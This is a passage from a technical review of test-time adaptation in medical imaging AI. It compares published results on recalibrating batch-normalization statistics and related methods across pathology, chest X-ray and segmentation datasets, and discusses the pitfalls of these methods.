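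Accuracy at the fifth hospital is also hard to predict. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many networks that had reached 95% on the training hospitals. At the fifth hospital, their accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging ten training runs of each network, and strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, only reduced it. The gain from any adaptation method therefore depends heavily on which unadapted network a study starts with.

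### Accuracy by number of target images

Eastwood and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images from one Camelyon17 hospital, where it reached 99.3% accuracy. On the other four hospitals, it averaged 55.8% without adaptation. They then adapted it with different numbers of unlabeled images from those four hospitals. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Target images per class | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 | Over 15,000 |
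|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | 82.6 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 82.5 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| Histogram matching | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 89.7 |

Pseudo-labeling and histogram matching both change the network's learned weights. Pseudo-labeling retrains the network on its own predictions as if they were correct. Histogram matching is Eastwood and colleagues' method, described earlier.

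The first ten images (five per class) gave 95% of recalibration's total gain. Recalibration needs few images partly because it estimates only one mean and one variance per channel, and each image supplies many values. In a standard ResNet-18, a 96 × 96 patch gives each channel 48 × 48 = 2,304 values after the first convolution and 3 × 3 = 9 in the last layers. The stain also affects patches from one hospital in broadly the same way, so a few patches show most of its effect.

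The experiment also benefited from choosing exactly five tumor patches and five normal ones for each sample of ten. Suppose each patch gives one independent value for the channel in the earlier worked example, which averages 0 in healthy tissue and 4 in diseased tissue, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Ten patches drawn at random from a balanced pool estimate the channel's mean with a standard error of 0.71. Taking five patches from each class lowers the standard error to 0.32, because the number of tumor patches no longer varies by chance. A hospital without labels cannot balance its sample this way.

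Recalibration accuracy did not rise above 84% with more images, about 15 points below the accuracy at the source hospital. With that many images, the estimates of the mean and variance were precise, so the remaining errors probably come from differences that these statistics do not capture. Retraining weights can correct some of these differences but needs more data. Pseudo-labeling, for example, was no better than recalibration with 50 images per class but nearly 7 points better with more than 15,000. Eastwood and colleagues chose settings for the methods they compared using labeled target images, and they acknowledge that such labels are rarely available in practice. Recalibration has no settings to choose, so this can only have favored the methods that retrain weights.

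### Fused statistics and color augmentation

Chattopadhyay, Gehlot and Singhal (2022), in *FUSION*, tested a blend of old and new statistics for differences in stain. The network first processes the new hospital's patches with batch statistics while keeping a moving average of them. It then classifies every patch using those averages, now frozen, which amounts to site calibration. In each layer FUSION combines two versions of the normalized activation:

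β · (x − μ_target) / σ_target + (1 − β) · (x − μ_source) / σ_source

Setting β = 1 gives site calibration, and β = 0 gives the unadapted network. This blend averages the two normalized values, whereas Schneider and colleagues' blend averages the statistics. Neither blend, nor recalibration itself, can correct blur or uneven staining.

The moving average discards its starting values slowly. When each new batch contributes 10%, a common setting, the stored statistics still make up 35% of the average after 10 batches and 1% after 44. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of batches, while the size of each batch made little difference, and they suggest this slow updating as the reason.

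In the main experiment, they trained an EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on 14,867 patches from one Camelyon17 hospital and tested it on the other four. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tumor patches and on normal patches. They trained a second version with color augmentation, which randomly changes the hue, saturation and brightness of the training images. The table averages the results over the four test hospitals.

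| Method | Trained without color augmentation | Trained with color augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Recoloring patches to match a reference (Vahadane method) | 70.9% | 83.5% |
| Batch statistics, unrepresentative batches | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Batch statistics, representative batches | 85.8% | 91.0% |
| Site calibration | 85.9% | 91.5% |
| FUSION blend | 86.6% | 93.1% |

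Color augmentation alone did nearly as well as site calibration alone, and combining them worked better than either. However, the gain from site calibration fell from 32.5 points to 7.5 when the network was trained with color augmentation. A developer who can still retrain can therefore get much of the benefit before any hospital installs the network. Many of the largest published gains from recalibration, including the 32.5 points here, come from networks trained with little variation in color.

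The main danger, shown in the third row of the table, is using batches that do not reflect the hospital's mix of tumor and normal patches. With such batches, batch statistics lowered the better network from 84.0% to 53.1%, close to guessing.

The extra gain from blending was 0.7 points without color augmentation and 1.6 with it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose β by searching over four values from 0.6 to 0.9, and part of the extra gain may come from this search. A hospital with no labels could not score the candidates, so it would have to use a value chosen elsewhere.

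The same paper also reports that all the adaptation methods lowered accuracy for one pair of training and target centers in TUPAC, a collection of breast-tumor images from three centers. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues had a network outline tumors on Camelyon17, site calibration raised the Dice score by 2 to 8 points at three hospitals and lowered it from 50.5 to 41.0 at the fourth. The unadapted scores had a reported uncertainty of 8 to 14 points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

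### A 2026 comparison of five architectures

Most of the results so far are from 2021 and 2022. A newer and much larger comparison is less favorable. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, tested 16 adaptation methods and an unadapted baseline on five architectures, in 2,958 runs. Two of the architectures, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3, are convolutional networks with batch normalization. The other three, Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and the pathology foundation model Phikon-v2, are transformers.

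The networks were trained on PatchCamelyon, an earlier set of lymph-node patches from two hospitals, and adapted separately to 15,000 patches from each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals. A second test, on a nine-class problem in colorectal tissue, used 100,000 patches for training and about 7,000 from a different group of patients for adaptation.

Batch-adapted inference (BN-Adapt) lowered the average AUC by 0.016 and raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, by 0.010. The average understates the loss for convolutional networks, because the other three of the five architectures have no stored statistics to replace. Convolutional networks account for 84 of the 174 BN-Adapt runs. If BN-Adapt changed nothing in the other 90 runs, it lowered the average AUC of convolutional networks by about 0.033 and raised their calibration error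 by about 0.021. The other methods did little better, and none raised the average AUC by more than 0.001.

The choice of score is probably the most important of several differences that could explain why recalibration gained 28 points in one study and lost ground in another. AUC depends only on how a network ranks images, so the cut-off doesn't affect it. On a new stain, a network may call almost every patch normal, which gives a balanced accuracy near 50%, while still ranking tumor patches above normal ones. Correcting the cut-off could then add 40 points of balanced accuracy without changing the AUC. Some of the gains of 2021 and 2022 may have come from correcting the cut-off in this way, in which case choosing a new cut-off without recalibration would have produced them too.

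The newer test also involved a milder shift. Both hospitals that supplied PatchCamelyon contributed slides to Camelyon17, so two of the five targets were not new hospitals. Averaging over two datasets and several hospitals can also mask a large gain at one hospital if performance drops at others.

#### What adaptation changes in a transformer

Transformers with layer normalization have no stored statistics to recalibrate, but each normalization layer has a learned scale and offset, and methods that adapt normalization in a transformer usually retrain these. Tent, for example, adjusts the scale and offset to make the network's predictions more confident, which is a form of training on unlabeled images and carries risks that recalibration does not. Bahumanya and colleagues updated only the last normalization blocks and the final linear layer of their transformers. Results for adapted transformers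 are therefore not evidence about recalibration.

A closer equivalent is to correct the features that a transformer produces. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested this using ComBat, a method from genomics that estimates and removes a shift and a scale for each feature at each site. The paper reports a robustness score on four datasets under different strengths of association between hospital and diagnosis. For the foundation model CONCH, ComBat changed the average score from 85.0 to 84.0 with one way of combining patches into a slide-level prediction, and from 81.4 to 81.7 with another. Scores on individual datasets changed more, with one gaining 7.8 points and another losing 4.4. If one hospital sends most of the cancer cases, removing what is distinctive about that hospital also removes some of what is distinctive about cancer. Prevalence causes the same problem for recalibration.

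Camelyon17 remains in use, for example in the 2026 study by Vadlamani and colleagues described earlier, but much current work on the dataset starts from frozen foundation models. *PRISM* (2026) compares eight of them on every ordered pair of the five hospitals and finds that calibration at a new hospital depends mostly on which hospital is the target. Replacing stored statistics is not an option for models like these, so the earlier Camelyon17 results matter mainly for the convolutional networks that developers still build and hospitals still run.

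#### Whether the network looks at the same tissue

Bahumanya and colleagues were mainly interested in explanations, the heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. They computed a map before and after adaptation and compared them with an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. The index averages six measures, including the correlation between the maps and the overlap between their most influential regions.

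Batch-adapted inference scored 0.633 on ResNet-50 and 0.479 on EfficientNet-B3, the lowest of any method on both networks. It scored 1.000 on the three transformers, which is the score when nothing changes. Recalibrating a convolutional network can therefore change the apparent reasons for a prediction that pathologists or auditors see in these maps, even if the prediction stays the same.

The original map comes from a network that was misreading the new stain, so a successful correction should change it, and Bahumanya and colleagues agree that some change may be appropriate. The index does not measure whether the new map fits the tumor better. T3A, which adjusts only the final classification step, left the maps identical but lowered the average AUC by 0.134, so an unchanged map does not show that a method is safe.

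### Chest X-rays and other images

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration on a more realistic mix of disease in *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*. They took DenseNet-121 classifiers trained on either CheXpert or NIH, two public X-ray collections, and tested them on other collections, including MIMIC and VinDr. They recalibrated on batches of 64 X-rays. The table shows the AUC multiplied by 100, first averaged over five or six diseases and then for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) alone.

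| Training set → new set | Average, unadapted | Average, recalibrated | Pneumothorax, unadapted | Pneumothorax, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert → MIMIC | 66.7 | 68.1 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| CheXpert → VinDr | 80.5 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 87.7 |
| CheXpert → NIH | 64.6 | 67.0 | 64.1 | 69.4 |
| NIH → MIMIC | 64.2 | 63.6 | 57.5 | 48.3 |
| NIH → VinDr | 80.6 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| NIH → CheXpert | 76.0 | 76.2 | 71.2 | 56.7 |

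Recalibration raised the average score in five of the six transfers, and the mean gain across all six was 1.75 points. The scores measure ranking, so a shifted cut-off cannot explain the gains. But the NIH-to-CheXpert average barely moved because large changes for individual conditions canceled out. The score for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) rose from 71.7 to 79.9, while the score for pneumothorax fell by 14.5 points.

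Jeong and colleagues attribute such drops to the rarity of diseases like pneumothorax. Rarity may contribute, but it does not explain why recalibration improved pneumothorax detection in the other four transfers. Both failures came from the network trained on the NIH collection, so how that network recognizes pneumothorax probably matters too. Batch statistics could also have added noise, because each batch shifts the scores differently and AUC compares X-rays across batches.

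The paper's own method keeps the batch normalization layers and also retrains their scale and offset, giving less weight to images whose predicted diseases rarely occur together. It raised the average AUC by about 2.6 points across the six transfers, but the AUC for pneumothorax still fell from 71.2 to 66.1 in the NIH-to-CheXpert transfer.

Evidence from other kinds of images is thinner. In *CF-NODE*, G and Parashar (2026) trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease on one collection of retinal photographs and tested it on five others. They compared their method with Tent, EATA, SAR and T3A, all of which change more than the stored statistics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recalibration. Their argument against batch methods still applies to recalibration. Retinal photographs may arrive one at a time, from different cameras and clinics, and consecutive patients may come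 from different populations.

Differences between equipment vendors are a familiar problem in mammography, and researchers have tried methods more complex than replacing the statistics. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Mammogram Image Classification* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used an image-to-image network. *Vendor-independent soft tissue lesion detection* (2018) used adversarial training, which pushes a network toward features that do not reveal the vendor. Neither study shows whether replacing the statistics would have been enough. For ultrasound, the main evidence is the fatty-liver study described earlier, which deliberately varied the mix of patients.

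### Balanced patches from a few slides

The Camelyon17 gains are real measurements, but a pathology laboratory would use recalibration under different conditions.

The first difference is the mix of tissue. In all but one of the 50 annotated slides, normal patches outnumbered or equaled tumor patches before the WILDS builders balanced the classes. If recalibration gave 84% accuracy on both tumor and normal patches, then on a slide where 1% of patches contain tumor, only about one flagged patch in 20 would be a true positive. This assumes that the new statistics work as well as they did in the balanced test. Statistics computed on whole slides would describe mostly normal tissue, which the worked example suggests would raise the false-positive rate further.

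Class balance is also hard to avoid in an experiment. *PRISM* first tried to split each hospital's patches so that no slide appeared in more than one part of the data. Because the tumor patches were concentrated in two or three of about ten slides per hospital, the share of tumor patches ranged from 0.1% to 83% between parts. At one hospital it was 5.8% in the training part and 81% in the test part. Differences in calibration would have reflected tumor prevalence rather than the hospital, so *PRISM* uses exactly balanced parts. This is sensible for comparing models, but it removes the variation most likely to make recalibration fail.

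The tests also draw each batch from a single hospital, whereas a laboratory that reads slides for several clinics may mix stains in a batch. Staining can also vary from slide to slide within one hospital. Vadlamani and colleagues included a separate term for each slide in their statistical correction to account for this variation, which a single mean per hospital cannot do.

The 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent patches would. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and often a tumor, so a network tends to get many of them right or wrong together. If the correlation between the results for two patches from the same slide is only 0.05, and the slides contribute equally, the test set is equivalent to about 200 independent patches. At 84% accuracy, the margin of error is then about 5 percentage points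 either way, whereas treating the patches as independent gives 0.25 points. Miller and colleagues suggested that similar patches may explain part of the variation in accuracy between networks. When they filled a photograph test set with altered copies of a few images, accuracy varied much more from network to network.

Patch accuracy also does not measure whether the software diagnoses patients correctly. A pathologist needs to know whether a patient's lymph nodes contain cancer, and one false-positive patch may be enough to flag a healthy patient's slide. How often that happens depends on how the software combines thousands of patch results. Neither Eastwood and colleagues nor Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this step, and Bahumanya and colleagues list whole-slide analysis as a possible source of further failures.

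## Segmentation tests with statistics from one volume, one patient or one site

Segmentation is the outlining of organs or lesions. Researchers usually score it scan by scan with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and reference outlines from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (identical). These per-scan scores are closer to what a hospital needs than the patch accuracy of the Camelyon17 tests. Some segmentation tests compute new statistics from a single image. In one set of experiments, this raised the Dice score by more than 20 points for some pairs of hospitals and lowered it by 41 points in the worst case.

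### Computing the statistics from one scan

Many segmentation networks are two-dimensional and process a scan slice by slice. To get per-volume statistics, the software sends all the slices through the network as one batch and computes each channel's mean and variance over every position in every slice. The network then normalizes every slice with the same statistics.

Slices from the same scan get different corrections if the batch is smaller than the scan. Karani, Erdil and colleagues (2020), in *Test-time adaptable neural networks for robust medical image segmentation*, pass each scan through a two-dimensional network in batches of 16 successive slices. A batch covers half of a 32-slice prostate scan but only a sixteenth of a 256-slice brain scan. If a network recomputed its statistics for each batch, the top of the head and the base of the skull would get different corrections, although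 the same scanner produced both. The problem is worst when each batch is a single slice. In a slice above or below the organ, the channels that detect the organ vary little. Dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies weak responses and can produce false outlines.

With a three-dimensional network, a whole scan rarely fits in a graphics processor's memory, so the software cuts it into overlapping patches, often 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, and combines the results. The simplest approach is to recompute the statistics for each patch, but a patch inside a large tumor and a patch of healthy tissue then get different corrections, and a voxel where two patches overlap is corrected in two different ways.

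The alternative is to collect statistics from all the patches, then run the network again with those statistics held fixed. The variance of the whole scan is the average of the patch variances plus the variance of the patch means, but the moving averages in standard software keep only the average of the variances. If two patches each have variance 1 and their means are 0 and 4, the software stores a variance of 1 when the true value is 5. The network then divides by a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.24. Because each layer's statistics depend on the corrections in earlier layers, an exact calculation needs a separate pass over all the patches for each normalization layer.

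#### Background, padding and field of view

Empty voxels count toward the statistics as much as tissue does. They include the air around the patient, the zeros that pad images to the same size, and anything preprocessing has blanked out. Karani and colleagues, for example, crop or pad every slice to 256 × 256 pixels and, in their brain scans, set everything outside the brain to zero.

Suppose a first-layer channel averages 2 in tissue, with a variance of 1, and is exactly 0 in empty voxels. If a quarter of the volume is empty, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so average tissue has a normalized value of 0.41. If a looser crop leaves half the volume empty, the mean falls to 1 and the standard deviation stays at 1.22, so the same tissue has a value of 0.82, twice as high, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

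A different field of view has a similar effect. A CT scan from chest to pelvis contains much more lung than an abdominal scan, so the two give different statistics even when they show the same liver. It is safest to crop, pad and resample new scans exactly as in training. Burns and Steinhardt's experiment with cropped photographs, described earlier, supports this for small images.

Stored and per-volume statistics can also differ because of how developers choose training patches, even for a scan from a training hospital. Most patches of a scan contain no lesion, so many training programs deliberately oversample those that do. The stored statistics then describe this enriched mix, whereas per-volume statistics describe the whole scan. A developer can measure the effect by testing per-volume statistics on labeled source scans, where any loss of accuracy comes from the procedure rather than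 a new scanner.

Per-patient statistics work best if the patient's scans share a protocol, since one mean cannot suit both T1- and T2-weighted images.

#### Similarity to instance normalization

Per-volume recalibration is close to using instance normalization in a network trained without it. In a training batch of ten images from different patients, each image supplies a tenth of the values used to compute the mean and variance, so one patient's unusual anatomy has little effect on them. In per-volume recalibration, all the values come from one patient, so unusual anatomy has its full effect.

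Training batch size therefore probably affects how well a network tolerates the change. Three-dimensional networks often train on only two scans at a time, so each scan supplies half the values used to compute the batch statistics. These networks should tolerate single-scan statistics better than networks trained on large batches, although the studies below do not test this.

### InTEnt and statistics from a single image

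In *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt*, Dong, Konz and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of single-image statistics. They segmented gray matter in spinal cord MRI from four sites, lungs in chest X-rays from three collections, and blood vessels in retinal photographs from three collections. For each task they trained a U-Net, a common segmentation network, on each site or collection in turn and tested it on each of the others, which gave 24 source-target pairs. They trained with batches of ten images, repeated every experiment ten times and reset the network after each test image.

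The table gives the Dice score for each training site, averaged over the other sites in the same task. The "one test image" column uses only the statistics of the image that the network is segmenting.

| Training site | Stored statistics | One test image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord, site 1 | 49.0 | 56.0 | +7.0 |
| Spinal cord, site 2 | 72.9 | 65.8 | −7.1 |
| Spinal cord, site 3 | 34.0 | 47.3 | +13.3 |
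| Spinal cord, site 4 | 75.3 | 63.2 | −12.1 |
| Chest X-ray, CHN | 90.7 | 95.8 | +5.1 |
| Chest X-ray, MCU | 80.4 | 93.4 | +13.0 |
| Chest X-ray, JSRT | 77.5 | 89.8 | +12.3 |
| Retina, CHASE | 46.4 | 57.5 | +11.1 |
| Retina, HRF | 57.7 | 58.3 | +0.6 |
| Retina, RITE | 55.9 | 61.0 | +5.1 |
| Mean of the ten sites | 64.0 | 68.8 | +4.8 |

These means weight each training site equally. Weighting each of the 24 pairs equally gives a mean of 63.0 with stored statistics and 67.0 with single-image statistics. Single-image statistics raised the score in 16 pairs and lowered it in eight.

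Individual source-target pairs account for much of the variation. The largest gain was from JSRT to MCU, where the score rose from 62.8 to 88.9. The largest loss was from spinal cord site 4 to site 1, where the score fell from 86.0 to 44.8, making a fairly good network nearly useless. The network trained at site 4 improved slightly at the other two sites, by 3.5 and 1.4 points, so its poor average comes entirely from site 1.

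Adaptation helped least when the network already worked well. Four of the seven pairs with a Dice score above 80 before adaptation got worse. Eight of the ten that started below 60 improved, though often not enough to be useful. From spinal cord site 3 to site 2, for example, the score rose from 1.3 to 24.9.

The target anatomy probably explains part of the difference between tasks. Lungs fill a large and fairly constant share of every chest X-ray, so one image represents its collection well. The gray matter of the spinal cord is small, so most of the image shows other tissue. Dong and colleagues show an example in which the unadapted network missed part of the gray matter, and the network with single-image statistics labeled tissue outside it as gray matter. The spinal cord test also used single slices. Statistics from all of a patient's slices would be steadier and might avoid some of the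 losses, but Dong and colleagues did not test them.

#### Choosing between old and new statistics

Averaged over the ten training sites, the best fixed blend gave the stored statistics 40% of the weight and scored 71.2, higher than using either the stored statistics or the test image's own statistics alone. The best weight varied by training site, however. The network trained at spinal cord site 2 did best with only its stored statistics, and the one trained on CHASE did best with only the test image's.

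A hospital without labels cannot find the best setting, so Dong and colleagues average over several. Their method, InTEnt, runs six versions of the network on each image: one with stored statistics, one with the image's own, and four with blends of the two. It then averages the six predictions, giving more weight to versions with low entropy, whose predictions for individual pixels are close to a definite yes or no. It measures entropy separately for the predicted organ and the background, so a large, easy background does not dominate. The six runs took about 0.06 seconds per image.

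InTEnt scored 71.6, 2.9 points above the best competing method. Most of the benefit came from averaging, since six predictions averaged with equal weights scored 71.4. The prediction with the lowest entropy scored only 69.4 on its own, so a confident prediction did not reliably indicate that the statistics were right.

The averaging mainly protects against cases where single-image statistics do badly. From site 4 to site 1, InTEnt scored 83.3, close to the unadapted network's 86.0 and far above the 44.8 from single-image statistics. From site 3 to site 2, it scored 12.4, half the 24.9 from single-image statistics. This is a sensible trade for a clinical tool, since neither score in the second case would be usable.

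#### How little the learned scale and offset matter

Tent and similar methods recompute the statistics and retrain each layer's learned scale and offset. Dong and colleagues separated the two effects by running the plain network and each method with the same statistics. With the test image's statistics, the plain network scored 68.8, Tent 68.7 and a related method, SAR, 68.4. With stored statistics, the plain network scored 64.0, Tent 63.7 and SAR 64.2. Retraining usually changed a score by less than one point, and the largest changes in any pair were a gain of 4.8 and a loss of 3.2.

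This result helps in interpreting the many papers that report Tent but not plain recalibration. If most of Tent's gain comes from the recalibrated statistics, its score is a rough estimate of what recalibration alone would have achieved with the same batches. The estimate is less reliable when a method makes many updates or carries them over from one patient to the next.

### Site calibration for brain extraction

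Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A generalizable brain extraction net (BEN) for multimodal MRI data*, used statistics from a whole site. Brain extraction, often the first step in analyzing a brain scan, separates the brain from the skull and other tissue. Yu and colleagues trained a two-dimensional U-Net on mouse scans from an 11.7-tesla machine and transferred it to 17 other datasets covering five species, several kinds of MRI and field strengths from 1.5 to 11.7 tesla.

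They adapt the network by site calibration, which they call AdaBN after Li and colleagues' method. The table shows the results without target labels, converted to a 0–100 scale.

| Change | Unadapted | BEN, no target labels |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7 T to 9.4 T | 42 | 97 |
| 11.7 T to 7 T | 81 | 95 |
| 9.4 T to 7 T | 61 | 91 |
| Mouse T2-weighted scans to three other kinds of MRI | 40–77 | 93–95 |

The unadapted scores are low even though Yu and colleagues had already rescaled each scan's brightness using its 1st and 99th percentiles, so standardizing the input was not enough, at least for this network. This fits the earlier argument that some scanner changes differ from channel to channel.

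However, the table does not isolate the effect of the new statistics, because the scores are for the whole BEN system, which also retrains the network on its own most certain predictions. The task is also favorable because every scan contains one brain, whereas in tumor segmentation the target is missing from some patients.

New statistics alone were not enough to adapt the network to another species. Yu and colleagues explain that species differ in brain structure and geometry as well as image intensity, so they added labeled scans. To reach a Dice score of 95, BEN needed two labeled scans for the rat, three for humans, and five each for the marmoset and macaque. Fine-tuning the mouse network or training a new one from scratch took at least 10 to 15 labeled scans for the rat, marmoset and macaque, but only three for humans, the same as BEN. Similarly, new statistics can probably correct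 for differences in how hospitals' scanners render anatomy, but children's brains or brains after surgery may need labeled examples.

For a new dataset, Yu and colleagues recommend starting from the weights for the closest species, adapting without labels, and labeling a few scans if the result is poor. They also advise choosing scans for retraining or fine-tuning that represent the target group, including any brain injury. The same advice makes sense for a site-calibration pool, because statistics from healthy volunteers may not suit a ward of stroke patients.

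### Matching a new hospital to a training hospital

The prostate MRI study *Adaptation of a Multi-Site Network to a New Clinical Site* (2022) uses target statistics to identify a similar site. It starts from a network with domain-specific batch normalization, in which all the training hospitals share convolution weights but each has its own normalization layers, including learned scales and offsets.

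A network with separate normalization layers for each training hospital has none for a new hospital. The method computes batch-normalization statistics from the new hospital's unlabeled scans and compares them with each training hospital's statistics in an embedded space, a compressed representation in which similar sets of parameters lie close together. It picks the nearest training hospital. On public prostate data from six institutions, the method outperformed the other adaptation and generalization methods in the study.

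Matching has an advantage over plain recalibration if the network then uses the matched hospital's layers, because training used labels to fit the scales and offsets in those layers to that hospital's statistics. Recalibration pairs new statistics with scales and offsets learned for other images. However, matching is limited by how good the nearest match is, and a scanner unlike any in training has no good match. Differences between patients can also distort the comparison. For example, a hospital that sees mostly enlarged prostates may resemble a training hospital with similar patients but a different scanner.

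### Adapting other parts of the process

#### A small network in front of the main one

Karani and colleagues adapt the image rather than the segmentation network. They place a small module of three convolutional layers in front of a U-Net and train both together on the source data. For each scan from the new hospital, they freeze the U-Net and retrain only the module. The module uses small neighborhoods of pixels, so it can change contrast but cannot easily move or add anatomy.

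Without labels, retraining needs some other target. Karani and colleagues train a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to repair damaged segmentations. They create its training examples by copying random blocks of a correct segmentation to the wrong places. For each new scan, the procedure is as follows:

1. The U-Net segments the scan, and the autoencoder turns the result into a more plausible one.
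2. The software adjusts the module to bring the U-Net's output closer to the repaired version.
3. It repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times and keeps the settings for which the autoencoder changed the output least.

The table shows Dice scores on the 0–100 scale. The "augmentation" column gives scores for training with random changes in the shape, brightness, contrast and noise of the images.

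| Target | Source training only | With augmentation | With augmentation and adapted module | Trained at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, T1-weighted, another center | 58.8 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| Brain, T2-weighted | 10.7 | 8.3 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Prostate, Zurich hospital | 58.6 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Prostate, PROMISE12 | 60.9 | 78.6 | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| Heart, right ventricle | 67.0 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 80.6 |

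Augmentation gave most of the improvement in the four tests where the MRI protocol did not change. It added 7 to 18 points, and the module then added 0 to 7 more. The Camelyon17 experiments with color augmentation showed the same pattern.

The exception is the switch from T1- to T2-weighted brain scans, where augmentation did not help and the module raised the score from 8.3 to 73.3. Unlike recalibration, the module can undo the contrast reversal between the two protocols, because it applies a nonlinear function to each pixel's neighborhood and so can make dark tissue bright and bright tissue dark. The first predictions were too poor for the autoencoder to repair, so Karani and colleagues started from an average segmentation of the source brains. This was easier because the T1- and T2-weighted scans came from the same project and were already roughly aligned.

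The method assumes that segmentations at the new hospital resemble those at the source, so it may wrongly alter an unusual organ toward the usual shape. It is also slow. The first scan from a new hospital took about an hour and each later one about 12 minutes on the hardware of the time, while recomputing statistics takes little longer than an ordinary run of the network. The reference outlines for the brain results came from another program, FreeSurfer, instead of human annotators.

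When Karani and colleagues retrained all the weights for each scan instead of freezing most of the network, the score dropped from 80.0 to 67.1 on the T1-weighted brain scans and from 85.8 to 60.6 on PROMISE12. The outlines became more plausible but less accurate at the edges.

#### Adaptive-UNet

Valanarasu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On-the-Fly Test-time Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation*, wanted a method that adapts to one image at a time with no retraining at the hospital. Their Adaptive-UNet has a second, frozen encoder, which they trained beforehand to reconstruct a varied collection of medical images. For each new scan, this encoder produces a domain code, a set of numbers that summarizes the type of image. Every normalization layer then computes

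z = γ · (σ(Y) · (X − μ(X)) / σ(X) + μ(Y)) + β

where X is the layer's activations and Y is the domain code. The layer standardizes the activations and then gives them the mean and standard deviation of the code, before applying the learned scale and offset. Ordinary recalibration stops after standardizing and applies γ and β at once. Valanarasu and colleagues call their layer adaptive batch normalization, but a developer has to build it in before training, so it cannot repair a network that a hospital already uses.

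They tested six transfers between the same three retinal collections that Dong and colleagues later used. The average Dice score was 55.3 without adaptation, 55.6 with Tent and 63.9 with Adaptive-UNet. Tent lowered the score in four of the six transfers, including a drop from 31.7 to 19.2 for a network trained on HRF and tested on CHASE. Adaptive-UNet raised the score in five of the six. Running Tent for ten rounds instead of one changed its retinal scores by at most 0.04 points, which again suggests that most of Tent's effect came from the new statistics. Each collection has only 18 to 40 images, so the results of individual transfers are uncertain.

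For the HRF and CHASE pair, the unadapted network scored 31.7 in this study and 61.9 in Dong and colleagues' study. The two teams used different network designs and training settings, so the starting network matters here, as it did on Camelyon17.

In a 3D experiment, Valanarasu and colleagues trained on T1-weighted MRI scans of brain tumors and tested on T1-weighted scans with contrast agent. The whole-tumor score was 48.7 without adaptation, 57.4 with Tent and 60.7 with Adaptive-UNet. In the reverse direction, it was 59.3 without adaptation, 68.3 with Tent and 65.1 with Adaptive-UNet. Scans without the agent do not show the enhancement it produces in part of the tumor, and no change of statistics can recover it. On those scans, the score for that part was 9.0 without adaptation, 6.6 with Tent and 8.8 with Adaptive-UNet.

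#### Twenty methods on seven kinds of image

*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, a more recent paper from December 2025, compares 20 methods on seven source-target pairs, all starting from a standard U-Net. The methods include Tent but not plain recalibration. The table compares Tent with the best-scoring method, SFDA-FSM, which changes the images' appearance by replacing part of their low-frequency content.

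| Images and target | Unadapted | Tent | SFDA-FSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Colorectal tissue | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.1 |
| Skin lesions | 85.3 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
| Chest X-ray | 90.9 | 93.3 | 96.6 |

Tent's changes were small, from a loss of 1.4 points on colorectal tissue to a gain of 2.3 on chest X-rays. On colorectal tissue, only six of the 20 methods improved on the unadapted network. SFDA-FSM's results look much better, but on colorectal tissue and chest X-rays it scored higher than the unadapted network did on held-out images from its own training hospital (83.6 and 95.6). This could be because the target images are easier to segment, and it makes the size of the gain harder to interpret.

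The benchmark's brain test comes closest to a change of hospital system. It trains on 1,350 adult glioma cases and tests on 60 from sub-Saharan Africa, where scanners, protocols and patients all differ. The average Dice score fell from 70.5 on held-out source cases to 59.5 on the African cases. The four families of methods raised it to between 62.7 and 64.1 on average, and the best single method reached 66.8, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The benchmark has no prostate or heart pair, so the older results from Karani and colleagues remain more informative for those organs.

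### Comparison with instance-normalized networks

A hospital that wants to normalize with statistics from a single scan can also use a network trained that way, such as one built with nnU-Net. A new scanner's gain and offset then largely cancel without a calibration step.

An instance-normalized network could also be safer than a recalibrated one when lesion burden varies. Both compute a mean that rises as a lesion fills more of the patch, as derived earlier. The instance-normalized network is trained with this effect present and with correct outlines, so it can partly compensate. The batch-normalized network is first exposed to the effect at the new hospital.

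The experiments in this section do not test that prediction. Dong, Yu, Valanarasu, Karani and their colleagues all used batch-normalized networks, and none of them reports results for an otherwise identical network with instance normalization. Comparing a recalibrated U-Net with nnU-Net would not settle the question, because nnU-Net also sets its own preprocessing, patch size and augmentation. A fair test would train two networks that differ only in normalization and score both on data from new hospitals, evaluating the batch-normalized network once with stored statistics and once with per-volume statistics.

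The closest evidence comes from Schneider and colleagues' tests on corrupted photographs. A batch-normalized network that blended in the statistics of one test image did about as well as a network with group normalization, which also relies on single images (errors of 71.4% and 72.4%). The batch-normalized network did clearly better only when it had many images with the same corruption. If medical scans behave similarly, recalibrating from one scan would offer little advantage over training a network with instance normalization.

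## Controlled tests with unbalanced, small and mixed batches

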